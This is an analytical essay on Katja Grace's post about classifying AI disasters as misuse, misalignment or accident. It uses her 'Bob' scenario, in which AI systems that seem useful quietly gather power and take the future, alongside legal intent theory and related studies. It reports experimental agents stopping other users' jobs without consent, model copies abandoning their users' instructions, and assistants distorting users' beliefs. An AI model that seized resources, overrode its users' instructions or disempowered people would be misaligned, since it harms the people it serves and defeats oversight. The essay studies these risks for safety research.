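# Katja Grace's "Misalignment and misuse: whose values are manifest?" and the classification of AI risks

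## What does Grace's post argue?

Katja Grace's *Misalignment and misuse* (2020) is a blog post of about 500 words on how people classify AI disasters. Grace argues that the usual classes of misuse, misalignment and accident are a poor guide to a kind of disaster she thinks likely, in which people knowingly accept AI systems that serve them well now but will take the future later. The post appeared on 18 November 2020 on the website of AI Impacts, a research project on the likely effects of human-level AI, which Grace co-founded and where she is lead researcher. It came from her own blog, world spirit sock puppet, and she thanks the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for the conversation that led to it. Her background is in philosophy, economics and human ecology, and the economics shows in the post's focus on a trade between present benefits and the future.

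Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is aligned, or more specifically "intent aligned", if it is trying to do what we want it to do, and misaligned if it isn't. His stereotypical bad case is a system that wants there to be a lot of paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants human flourishing. Under this definition, a system that tries to do what we want but makes mistakes is still aligned.

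A threat model is an account of how a harm would come about. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes it as a systematic look at the particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. The power-seeking model, for example, concerns whether very capable AI systems will seek power, acquire it, and use it to wipe out or disempower humanity. Grace doesn't use the term, but her main example is a brief threat model, with a buyer, a product, a sequence of events and a harmful outcome.

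### How researchers sorted AI risks before the post

Accidents entered the discussion as a technical research topic. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines them as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real AI systems. The designer had one task in mind, but the system did something harmful and unexpected instead. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, had the right one but no practical way of checking it often, or trained the system on poor data. The paper's running example is a robot that cleans offices. If it is rewarded for an environment free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it never finds any.

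They treat deliberate harm separately. Near the end of the paper, they list "abuse" among neighbouring topics such as privacy and fairness, and ask how to prevent people from misusing machine learning systems to attack or harm others. Their example is a criminal who trains a "smart hacker" system to break into a website. Under this scheme, a misaligned AI counts as an accident, because somebody specified the goal badly and did not mean the robot to pursue the wrong one.

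In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the website Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) call the division into misuse and accidents a prevailing approach in the field, but they find it too narrow. They argue that both classes tend to direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. Policy then concentrates on that step too, for example through ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culpable users. Both classes also suggest that the danger would have been much smaller if one agent had behaved better, for example if a user had been less malicious or an engineer more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe reply that in many situations a change in one agent's behaviour would hardly affect the level of risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more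 useful than asking which event set it off.

They therefore add a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings, and how existing incentives shape decisions about the technology. Risks that come about in these ways are called structural risks, and they can arise even when everyone involved is competent and means no harm.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed brittle vision systems, which would make the crash a plain technical accident. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make their car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief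 executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that more or better engineers might have helped, but they consider the pressures on those engineers part of the cause.

They meant the structural perspective to supplement the older pair, and the older terms have lasted. Bales still uses their taxonomy to sort the harms in the polycrisis model. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2025) remarked that all the speakers at the event accepted at least misuse and misalignment, whatever else they disagreed about.

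### Grace's three definitions

Grace starts by defining three classes of AI risk. Misuse means that "the bad outcomes were wanted by the people involved". Misalignment means that the bad outcomes "were wanted by AI (and not by its human creators)". Accident means that the bad outcomes "were not wanted by those in power but ...".

Each definition depends on who wanted the outcome, so Grace's terms differ in meaning from the ones above even where the words are the same. She applies "misalignment" to a disaster, whereas Christiano applies it to a system, which can be misaligned before anything has gone wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe count any unethical use of AI as misuse, with malice as the clearest case, but Grace's wording requires that people wanted the bad result itself. An accident in her sense requires an error, though not necessarily an engineering error. Because she makes misalignment a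 separate class, her "accident" also excludes much of what Amodei and colleagues had included, a change some of her readers disputed.

Sorting disasters this way assumes that one can identify the party whose wishes a ruined future fulfils. Grace therefore asks in the post's subtitle, "whose values are manifest?", and answers with a case in which she thinks no single party fits.

### The Bob case

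Grace first describes a general pattern in which somebody can make AI that gives a set of people things they want, but doing so uses up resources that lie in the future or far away. The people who benefit either don't care about those resources or don't own them. Either condition is enough, so a person who cares somewhat about the distant future might still help use up its resources, because no owner can demand payment for them.

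Her example is an autonomous AI system that devises business strategy. Such systems are profitable, so many companies add them. Over the long run the systems accrue resources and influence, and their actual goal is for certain businesses to succeed nominally. That goal is close enough to an owner's goal to make the product worth buying, but it has so little value in itself that the future becomes worthless once the systems have the resources to pursue it without limit. "Nominally" presumably means that a firm could keep thriving on paper with nobody left to benefit.

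Now Bob, a business owner, is considering whether to get an AI system. His business will thrive with it and struggle without it, and the difference will change his life. He suspects that if this continues, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years. Grace thinks he probably won't hesitate. She points out that businesses don't hesitate to use petrol vehicles, even when the people involved believe that climate change will be a massive catastrophe in hundreds of years.

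Grace uses this comparison to answer an obvious doubt about whether anybody would knowingly go along with such a thing. The reply is fair, but it covers only Bob's part, because a petrol engine has no aims and so does not seek a hotter climate. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, had used nearly the same example two months earlier. He lists urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change among the risks that came from the combustion engine, and observes that it is hard to fault any one person or group for negligence or malice. Grace uses the example differently, to show drivers who foresee the harm and drive anyway.

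At the end of the story, the AI systems use everything in the universe to keep many twenty-first-century businesses thriving. Grace asks which of the three classes this outcome belongs to and finds reasons to put it in each.

The outcome satisfies the AI systems' strange new values, which points to misalignment. But it happened only because people like Bob chose it, and Grace stipulates that they did so knowingly. Bob preferred this outcome to a long and glorious human future in which his business did less well, and that, she writes, "sounds like misuse". The hedge is sensible, since one can dispute whether Bob wanted the loss of that future or merely put up with it. There may also be an accident, if lawmakers or the companies that built the technology left such a decision to Bob by mistake. This kind of accident doesn't require a bug in the software.

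### A bargain at everyone else's expense

Grace argues that the technology created a new option, which she sums up as "Bob has a great business, AI gets the future". She describes this option as better for Bob and better by the AI's values, but worse for the rest of the world. The table is a reconstruction of her prose argument, and each column ranks the two possible results from one point of view.

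| | For Bob | For the AI's values | For everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob adopts | 1st | 1st | 2nd |
| Bob does not | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |

Bob and the AI rank the results the same way, so if the decision is theirs, Bob adopts the AI. Everyone else ranks the results the opposite way but has no say. Economists call a harm that a deal imposes on people outside it an externality. Here the outside group is unusually large, because it includes everyone who might have lived in the long human future that Bob gave up.

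The table simplifies by using Bob to represent a whole class of buyers. Grace writes of "people like Bob", since one owner's refusal would do little if the others went ahead. The table's middle column can only show how well each result satisfies the AI's values once they exist. The technology creates those values along with the option, so there may be no AI with anything to gain before people build and adopt such systems. Grace's phrase that Bob and the AI "chose it together" therefore needn't imply a negotiation. Bob only has to buy the system, and the system has to use its position for its own ends.

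### What she concludes from it

Grace argues that the bargain required both Bob's misuse and the AI's misalignment. In legal terms, each would be a but-for cause, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without it. The systems would never gain control of the resources without someone like Bob adopting them, and if the systems' goals matched people's, the resources wouldn't end up in hollow companies. Whether fixing only one fault would have prevented the disaster depends on how it was fixed, which Grace doesn't discuss.

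Grace extends her point about joint causes to values. She argues that outcomes come from the interplay of choices driven by different values, so it isn't necessarily sensible to attribute an outcome to one entity's values or another's. This seems right as a point about explanation. The AI's goals alone don't explain how it came to have the universe at its disposal, nor do Bob's alone explain why the universe filled up with pointless businesses. But the final state reflects the AI's values far more than Bob's. Bob gets a good business for a lifetime, while the AI systems get everything else permanently, and Grace grants that theirs were the values satisfied. So the question in her subtitle has a fairly clear answer if it means whom the final state suits, but no single answer if it means whose values brought that state about.

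Any classification has awkward cases at its edges, so neither of these points would matter much for the three classes if cases like Bob's were rare. Grace claims that his isn't a "weird corner case" but a natural way for an economy to destroy the future. The argument's practical importance depends mostly on this claim, which is also the one she supports least. She gives no probability or data, only the comparison with petrol vehicles. She does describe a mechanism, and most of it is familiar. Firms buy what is profitable, the buyer gains soon, and the loss falls much later on people who had no part in the sale. The unfamiliar part is an AI system that stays useful to its owner while it gathers power for some other end. Grace assumes without argument that people will be able to build such systems and will find them profitable.

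Grace writes that the classes "seem less helpful" when one thinks about specific scenarios. She objects to putting the whole disaster under one of them. She doesn't call them meaningless, and could hardly do so, since she needs two of them to state her own conclusion about Bob and the AI.

Grace also doesn't offer a replacement. She doesn't mention structural risk, although the idea was available and fits much of the case, because many actors have incentives that push them towards a result that is bad for nearly everyone. The fit is incomplete because Dafoe's structural risks are hard to attribute to any person or group, whereas Bob suspects where his purchase leads and makes it anyway, and the AI has a goal that the outcome fulfils.

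## Did Bob want the bad outcome, or only foresee it?

Grace's definitions all depend on who wanted the bad outcome, and it is hard to say whether Bob did. He wants a thriving business, and nothing in the story suggests he would mind if the AI systems never took control.

Bob prefers a good business with a lost future to a worse business with a long human future, so in that sense he wanted what happened. But people often choose an option without wanting everything that comes with it. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) repeats a standard legal example of a patient who has a painful tooth removed. The patient prefers a painful hour at the dentist to more toothache later, yet it would be odd to say that the patient wanted the pain of the extraction.

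If wanting an outcome means preferring the whole package, harm included, Bob is a misuser, but so is nearly everyone who knowingly accepts a harmful side effect, including the people in Grace's comparison with petrol vehicles. If it means aiming at the harm, Bob isn't a misuser. He doesn't fit "accident" either, because Grace's definition requires an error and Bob makes none. He gets roughly what he expected. Lawmakers may have been wrong to leave the decision to him, but that doesn't affect how we should classify his own part.

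The same doubt arises about the AI systems. They want certain businesses to succeed nominally, and the worthless future is a by-product of that. One commenter on Grace's post would call this an "accident", because the bad part of the outcome is irrelevant to the AI and results from its other actions. However, the systems have to take the world's resources to get what they want, and Ashton notes that courts treat the necessary means to an end as directly intended. In a 1960 English case, a defendant had bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official. So there is a stronger case that the AI systems wanted people to lose control than that Bob did. Bob's plan doesn't require anyone to lose anything, since his business would do just as well if the systems handed everything back after his death.

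### How lawyers separate wanting from foreseeing

A close legal parallel to Bob's case is an example from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. Somebody puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. The bomber isn't trying to kill the passengers, but knows they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes.

Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, runs this example through a formal definition of intent by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, a person intends a result if they would have acted differently had that result been going to happen anyway. Suppose the plane's owner values the insurance money at 100, a shopping trip at 1 and the passengers' deaths at some negative number k. Planting the bomb is then worth 100 + k. In a simplified version of Ashton's calculation:

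- If the money were coming anyway, the owner would go shopping, which is worth 101.
- If the deaths were going to happen anyway, shopping would be worth only 1 + k, so the owner would still plant the bomb.

The owner therefore directly intends the payout and not the deaths. Likewise, Bob directly intends his business to thrive and not the loss of the future. He would have no reason to buy the system if his business were going to thrive without it, but he would still buy it if the future were already lost.

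Courts don't excuse the bomber on these grounds. They use a further category, oblique intent, for side effects that the defendant knew were virtually certain, and in England and Wales it can be enough for a murder conviction. In Ashton's formal version, one picks a threshold C between 0 and 1. A person obliquely intends a side effect if either of these holds:

- P(side effect, given the action) > C
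- P(side effect, given the action and the result the person was aiming for) > C

Conditioning on the intended result accounts for plans that are unlikely to succeed. A bomb with a 1.5% chance of exploding will probably kill nobody. But the owner collects the money only if the passengers die, so the probability that they die, given that the owner collects, is 1.

Bob is harder to convict than the bomber. His business can thrive for decades without the future being lost, because that loss depends on whether many other owners buy such systems too. English juries must also be sure that the death was a virtual certainty "as a result of the defendant's actions", and Bob's one purchase changes very little. The legal categories are more useful for describing Bob's state of mind than for deciding what he caused.

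A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, suggests borrowing five such categories for AI risk. The table lists them and adds a version of Bob for each.

| Legal grade | The commenter's gloss | Bob at this grade |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Roughly the same as misuse | He buys the system so that people will lose the future |
| Oblique intent | A known side effect | He is sure people will lose the future, and buys for the profit |
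| Recklessness | A known chance of a side effect | He thinks they may lose it, and buys anyway |
| Negligence | He should have known of the chance | He never thinks about it, although warnings are easy to find |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected him to know | He buys before anyone has reason to worry |

Only Bob's aims and knowledge differ between the rows. In each one he buys the same product and the AI systems end up with the universe. Grace first says he "suspects" that AI systems will take control, which makes him reckless under Ashton's description of recklessness as a conscious decision to take an unreasonable risk. She later stipulates that people like Bob chose the outcome knowingly, which moves him up to oblique intent. She never puts him in the top row, the only one the commenter equates with misuse.

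In a real economy, different owners would fall into different grades. Some would have read the warnings, and many would never have thought about the risk. A few might avoid finding out, but that wouldn't necessarily put them in a lower grade, because courts have sometimes treated wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. So even with five grades, there may be no single grade that fits the disaster as a whole.

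### Krueger's case against both words

Another commenter on Grace's post understood "accident" to mean only that the AI system's operator didn't want the bad outcome. This definition drops Grace's requirement of an error and treats misalignment as a kind of accident, much as Amodei and colleagues did. Bob's case then fits the scheme as an accident, because he operates the system and isn't aiming at the loss of the future, even though he foresaw it.

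The AI researcher David Krueger thinks this use of "accident" is too broad. "A known side-effect is not an accident," he wrote in the discussion under his post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). In the post, he argues that most existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) is structural, like climate change. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly and negligently, without accounting for the harm to others. He thinks this happens by default with any unregulated technology that can do great harm to outsiders.

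Krueger argues that in such a setting, the word "accident" absolves the people who researched, developed or deployed the technology. They should have known better, and some of them almost certainly did. To him, neither good intentions nor a failure to predict exactly how things went wrong is an excuse. He thinks "misuse" is no better, because it suggests that these people had nefarious purposes and got precisely what they intended. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will trade some risk to the world for a large personal benefit. Krueger later clarified that he objects mainly to using the two words as if every risk had to be one or the other.

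Bob closely resembles the people Krueger describes. The main difference is that they accept a chance of disaster, while Bob, in the stronger version of Grace's example, accepts the disaster itself.

*Two different meanings of "misuse"*, by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, gives some support to the claim that "misuse" suggests a villain. Shlegeris separates two threats that people call misuse. In one, AI lets weak actors, such as terrorists who want to design a bioweapon, do harm they couldn't do before. In the other, people who are already powerful use AI to gain far more power over everyone else. He warns that technical fixes, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests, help mostly with the weak actors, because the powerful ones may be the system's legitimate owners.

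Bob doesn't fit either meaning. He isn't trying to hurt anyone, and he ends up giving power away. Like the powerful actors, he is fully authorised to do what he does. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests would not refuse his request for a better business strategy. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a more recent list of bad scenarios, puts catastrophic misuse and concentration of power in separate families. Bob's story would probably go into a third, misalignment and loss of control. That family includes any scenario where AI disempowers humans, so we can put his story there without deciding what he wanted.

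Several readers disagreed with Krueger about the word "accident". Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounds more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them towards less caution. Steven Byrnes added that the official commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu, however, noted that people who work in road safety are giving up the word because it seems to excuse the driver. Shah and Byrnes seem right that the word doesn't always excuse anyone, but this doesn't answer Krueger's other complaint, that "accident" is a strange word for something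 people saw coming.

Byrnes instead proposed asking whether an artificial general intelligence (AGI) does things its designers specifically intended or things they never wanted. He would call every bad result of unwanted behaviour an accident, however reckless the people were. He finds the distinction useful because newcomers tend to assume that an AI catastrophe must involve somebody who wanted one. But he agreed with Krueger that intended behaviour can end in disaster without misuse. In his example, two countries at war each use an AGI to help them win, and humanity dies in the crossfire.

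The designers of Bob's system presumably wanted a profitable product, not one that takes over the universe, so by Byrnes's test the result is an accident. That is a reasonable answer for an engineer who wants to know whether the system behaved as designed. But the test leaves out Bob's foresight, because Bob didn't design the system.

Rob Bensinger drew nearly the same line, between bad outcomes that the developers intended and ones they didn't. He said that if somebody tries to become dictator but fails to solve alignment, the result is an accident, because it doesn't matter what you wanted from an AI "if you're completely unable to achieve that goal". Krueger asked whether "intend" meant that the developers sought the outcome or only that it was predictable, and Bensinger didn't reply in the thread.

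If intending a result means seeking it, Bob's case is an accident rather than a mixed case, because nobody sought the loss of the future. If predictable results also count as intended, and Bob can stand in for the developer, then the case is mixed and Bensinger's rule should settle it. But Bensinger's reason for the rule only covers plans that fail. The would-be dictator gets nothing he wanted, whereas Bob bought the system because he could expect a thriving business, and he gets one.

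When Evan R. Murphy suggested replacing "accident" with legal grades such as "gross negligence" or "recklessness", Bensinger replied that a machine learning researcher who doesn't feel reckless at work would conclude that the warning was meant for somebody else. He thought such terms direct attention to the developers' psychology and away from the properties of the AI. This is a good objection to using the grades as names for risks. They are more useful for describing what is wrong with Bob's conduct, which the three older classes do badly.

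### How people divide the cause between a user and an AI

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how ordinary people judge cases where a human and an AI system both contribute to a harm. Participants recruited online in the UK and the US read short stories about an AI system, a user called Henry Brown and a theft from hundreds of bank accounts. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could foresee the result. The scales were separate, so participants could rate one party higher without rating the other lower.

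In the second of their five studies, a little over fifty people read each version. In one version, Brown told the AI to make money quickly by breaking into the accounts. In another, he only asked it to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided on the theft by itself. In the last, the AI also came up with the goal. In a later study, the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The table gives the average causality ratings.

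| Who did what | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and means, AI hacked | 82 | 62 |
| User chose goal, AI chose to hack | 51 | 80 |
| AI chose goal and means, and hacked | 48 | 78 |
| AI chose goal and means, human hacked | 84 | 56 |
| AI chose goal, human chose to hack | 93 | 27 |

The ratings changed a lot depending on who decided to hack the bank, but whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no significant difference. Participants judged humans more harshly than AIs, giving a person who decided to hack the bank a rating of 93 and an AI that made the same decision 80.

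In most versions people gave substantial ratings to both parties, so they seem comfortable treating causation as a matter of degree. This fits Grace's claim that the outcome needed both Bob and the AI. It doesn't show which classification of risks is right, and Carro and Lagnado say they are describing people's judgments, not prescribing them. Bob's purchase also differs greatly from a theft, since it is legal, is one of very many, and does its damage centuries later. Carro and Lagnado cite earlier research in which people judged agents more leniently the further they were from the harm. If that holds over centuries, people might judge Bob leniently, but they haven't been asked about a case like his.

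The ratings also depended on how many parties the story mentioned. In the version where the AI chose to hack, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had failed to test the system properly. The user's causality rating fell from 51 to 38, even though the new story also had Brown go grocery shopping and leave the AI unsupervised. The AI's rating didn't change significantly. When they instead described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, the user's rating fell to 25. Grace's story is mostly about Bob and the AI, and mentions lawmakers and the technology's makers only briefly. A version that said more about them might make Bob look less responsible without changing anything he did.

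Bob foresees the loss of the future without wanting it. No user in these stories foresees the theft that way, but one developer comes close. In the version where Brown orders the theft, the developer had found during testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, and released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. Participants gave this developer 78 for blame and Brown 88, a significant but not large difference. Their causality ratings, 78 and 86, didn't differ significantly. The developer who had skipped proper testing got 82 on both measures, about the same as the one who knew. These two developers appear in different stories, one with a malicious user and the other with a careless user, so what they knew isn't the only difference between their cases. Still, participants blamed people heavily for a harm they had only risked, and it seems to have made little difference whether those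 people knew about the risk or merely should have known.

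## Would fixing misalignment or misuse alone have prevented it?

One commenter on Grace's post accepted her account of Bob and the AI but argued that if the outcome needed both a misuser and a misaligned AI, solving either problem would prevent it. The commenter saw this as a reason to keep the old categories, even though some disasters don't fit neatly under one of them.

The best objection to the post is that fixing either misalignment or misuse alone would have prevented the outcome. This follows from Grace's own claim that the outcome needed both causes. Similarly, a firefighter can put out a fire by removing either its fuel or its oxygen, without deciding which was the real cause. Even if Grace is right that neither Bob's values nor the AI's explain the outcome alone, "misuse" and "misalignment" could still be good names for two things to fix.

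The argument assumes that nothing replaces the cause we remove. If Bob refuses the system, other owners may still buy it, so solving misuse has to mean stopping nearly all of them. The argument also covers only the disaster in Grace's story, where systems with strange goals end up with everything. Solving misalignment rules out that disaster almost by definition, but people might lose control of the future in some other way.

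Replies to the comment differed on this. One reader took "solving misalignment" to mean intent alignment, and pointed out that Bob could still deploy a business-strategy AI and the failure would still occur. Bob might even be keener to deploy it, because it would really be trying to help his business succeed. A further reply was that an aligned AI would ultimately yield control of its resources to Bob, so the future wouldn't be worthless "even if every single human deploys such an AI".

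The optimistic reply seems right about Grace's ending. Her systems fill the universe with hollow businesses because that is their goal, which Bob doesn't share. But Bob does want his business to beat its rivals, and the rivals' systems would be just as loyal to their owners. Two honest lawyers can each serve a client faithfully while the lawsuit uses up the whole inheritance. The two readers disagree about whether many systems, each loyal to its owner, would produce a good result for everyone.

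### What happens when every user has their own agent

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested something close to this in *Worse Together*. They built 77 scenarios across four simulated settings in which several users' requests compete for a scarce resource, and ran up to five AI models in each setting. In every scenario, they compared a coordinator, a single agent serving all the users, with a team of agents that each served one user and could message each other.

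In one setting, researchers share an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers want their fixes merged before a software release. In a third, urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models. The first two rows show how much of the best achievable value each arrangement delivered. The clinic row shows how often the urgent patient got a timely appointment and the displaced patient was rebooked.

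| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the remaining setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as the teams did. In the computing setting, teams whose agents couldn't message each other did far worse still, reaching 7% and 2%.

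Some of this looks like a conflict between agents loyal to different users. In the computing setting, agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Oddly, runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

Much of the damage, however, came from agents that served their own users badly. As computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. At the clinic, Sonnet 5 agents often settled for a waiting list or self-care advice for their own urgent patient. In the meal and trip tasks, the user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before reading it. These are failures of competence, and more competent agents might avoid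 them even if conflicts of interest remained.

Paliskara and colleagues also found that stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's clinic teams from 71% to 95%, well above the coordinator. In the computing setting, adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value helped teams of four and eight outperform the coordinator, but not teams of sixteen. So separate agents don't have to produce a worse result, but someone has to be able to set rules for all of them. Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems that arise on their own may have no such leader. A market full of Bobs is one such system.

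The experiments differ greatly from Grace's story in other ways. The users are simulated, AI models helped write every scenario, and no agent gathers power across runs. Claude models judged whether an agent had consent to stop a job, and nobody checked those judgments against human ones, although the main scores were computed mechanically from logs.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises a similar worry, that harmless quirks in single agents might compound into bad group results. But a forum post with the same title quotes a more encouraging case from that research. Several copies of the model Mythos 5 had conflicting instructions for one shared codebase. They worked out that the others weren't hostile and held a tournament, and the losers gave up the codebase. They settled the conflict by abandoning what their users had asked for, so strictly loyal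 agents might not have reached this good result.

### If Bob refuses, others adopt anyway

Another commenter objected that Bob never gets to choose between the two futures. If he refuses to buy the system, other people will still use it and AI will take over anyway, so his decision affects only whether his business succeeds before then. The commenter thought Bob might welcome a contract that banned AI for every business, including his own.

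For example, suppose there are only two firms, Bob's and Carol's, and AI eventually takes control of the future if either owner adopts it. Let F be the value each owner places on the long human future, in the same units as profit. The numbers are invented, and each cell gives Bob's payoff, then Carol's.

| | Carol refuses | Carol adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Bob refuses | 5 + F, 5 + F | 1, 8 |
| Bob adopts | 8, 1 | 6, 6 |

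If Carol adopts, the future is gone whatever Bob does, so he adopts too and gets 6 instead of 1. If she refuses, he compares 8 with 5 + F. The result depends on F:

- **F below 1.** Both owners prefer a world where both adopt, and they would vote against a ban.
- **F between 1 and 3.** Both prefer a world where both refuse, but each does better by adopting whatever the other does. They would both sign a binding ban.
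- **F above 3.** Each is willing to refuse, provided the other can be trusted to refuse as well.

With thousands of firms, even owners who care a lot about the future may adopt. Suppose one more adopter raises the chance of a takeover by a tenth of a percentage point. An owner for whom F is 100 then loses an expected 0.1 by adopting and gains 3 in profit.

Grace stipulates that Bob preferred his outcome to the long human future, which puts him in the lowest range, where his values are the problem. If he were in the middle range, he wouldn't be a misuser in her sense, because he would have preferred the long human future and given something up to get it. So her claim that the disaster required Bob to be a misuser fails for such owners. But this case strengthens her broader point that an outcome needn't come from any one party's values, since the two owners together produce a result that both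 dislike. This is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural risk.

It also changes what solving misuse would require. Persuading Bob to care more about the future does nothing if F rises from 1.5 to 2.5. He and Carol need an enforceable agreement.

The commenter suspected that most people who truly expected a takeover would sign, and that most opponents of a ban would think a takeover unlikely, perhaps partly because their own incentives helped them believe it. Nobody has tested that directly. *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI* (Kube, 2026) reports a public goods experiment in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pot. People who couldn't use AI themselves contributed less when they knew that others in the group might be using it. But about the same share of people were willing to cooperate if others did, and a ban would rely on that willingness.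 The experiment concerned AI advice on how to play, so it is weak evidence about whether firms would agree to do without AI.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) work out a scenario like Bob's for a whole society. Krueger, who objected to calling such disasters accidents, is one of the co-authors. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably well fed, educated and cooperative. AI could weaken both kinds of influence without a sudden takeover.

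In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and pay for labour about 60%, so firms need people as customers and workers. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages, and selling to them is no longer worthwhile. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some oil-rich states. An automated police force has no officers who might refuse an order. Companies that gain from these changes can spend their wealth on lobbying and public persuasion, which makes it harder for people to protect their economic position through politics or culture.

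Firms go along with it for the same reason Bob does. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to fall behind competitors that hand decisions to AI. Eventually, almost all economic activity might serve AI operations with no relevance to people, much like a universe full of thriving businesses with no one to enjoy them.

Unlike in Grace's story, no AI system needs a strange goal of its own. Kulveit and colleagues write that society can drift away from human interests even while each system successfully follows its local goals. They conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this. If they are right, solving misalignment in the usual sense wouldn't prevent this kind of disaster. They also use "alignment" for whole societies, meaning how far a society's institutions satisfy what people want. Solving misalignment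 in that sense would be enough, but it is a much larger problem than getting Bob's system to obey Bob.

This partly answers readers who expected aligned systems to hand everything back to their owners. Bob might legally own the resources and live comfortably, while decisions about them are made too fast for him to follow. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder version of this "relative disempowerment", in which people stay wealthy but lose influence. A system trying to do what Bob wants would presumably slow down and explain itself if he asked, but he would then lose business to Carol, which brings back the coordination problem.

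Loyal systems might also help solve that problem by warning their owners where things are heading and negotiating a ban on their behalf. So intent alignment could help a lot here, even if it isn't enough by itself. Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates and tools for collective bargaining among their possible remedies. They are less hopeful about just limiting AI, for example with mandatory human oversight or taxes on AI revenue. The more a rule reduces profits, the stronger the incentive to evade it. Countries that limit AI may also end up with weaker economies than those that don't, so Bob's contract would have to bind governments too.

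Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios are unlikely to unfold so smoothly. He argues that they treat technology as the main driver of history and the public as onlookers. By his account, the many feedback loops Kulveit and colleagues describe all make matters worse, and none involve people noticing the trend and pushing back. As examples of such resistance, he cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12 and, more recently, hunger strikes against AI development and a screenwriters' strike for rules on AI use. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise.

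He also expects adoption to differ between the United States, the European Union and China because their institutions differ. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI. This break might come before the AI does and change its course.

If Jedlička is right, Bob is wrong to assume that others will adopt whatever he does. Public anger is one way to get the binding ban that Bob would sign. But the machine-breakers are a discouraging precedent, since Jedlička grants that their direct impact was often short-lived. Uneven adoption may not help either if the countries that adopt fastest also become the strongest. Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual pattern for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and that suppressing the unrest might entrench the existing order. His critique gives good reason to doubt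 that the slide is inevitable, but it doesn't establish how likely resistance is to succeed.

### Do people like what weakens their judgment?

Grace assumes, as do Kulveit and colleagues, that people will willingly adopt systems that later reduce their influence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, offer some evidence from ordinary life. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments, or take over decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what happened afterwards.

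Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. In some cases the assistant confirmed a user's belief in an elaborate conspiracy. In others it wrote complete messages to a user's romantic partner, which the user seemed to send unchanged.

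To see how users felt about this, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds. Ratings were also above average where users had visibly come to hold false beliefs. They were well below average where there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, and these users often expressed regret.

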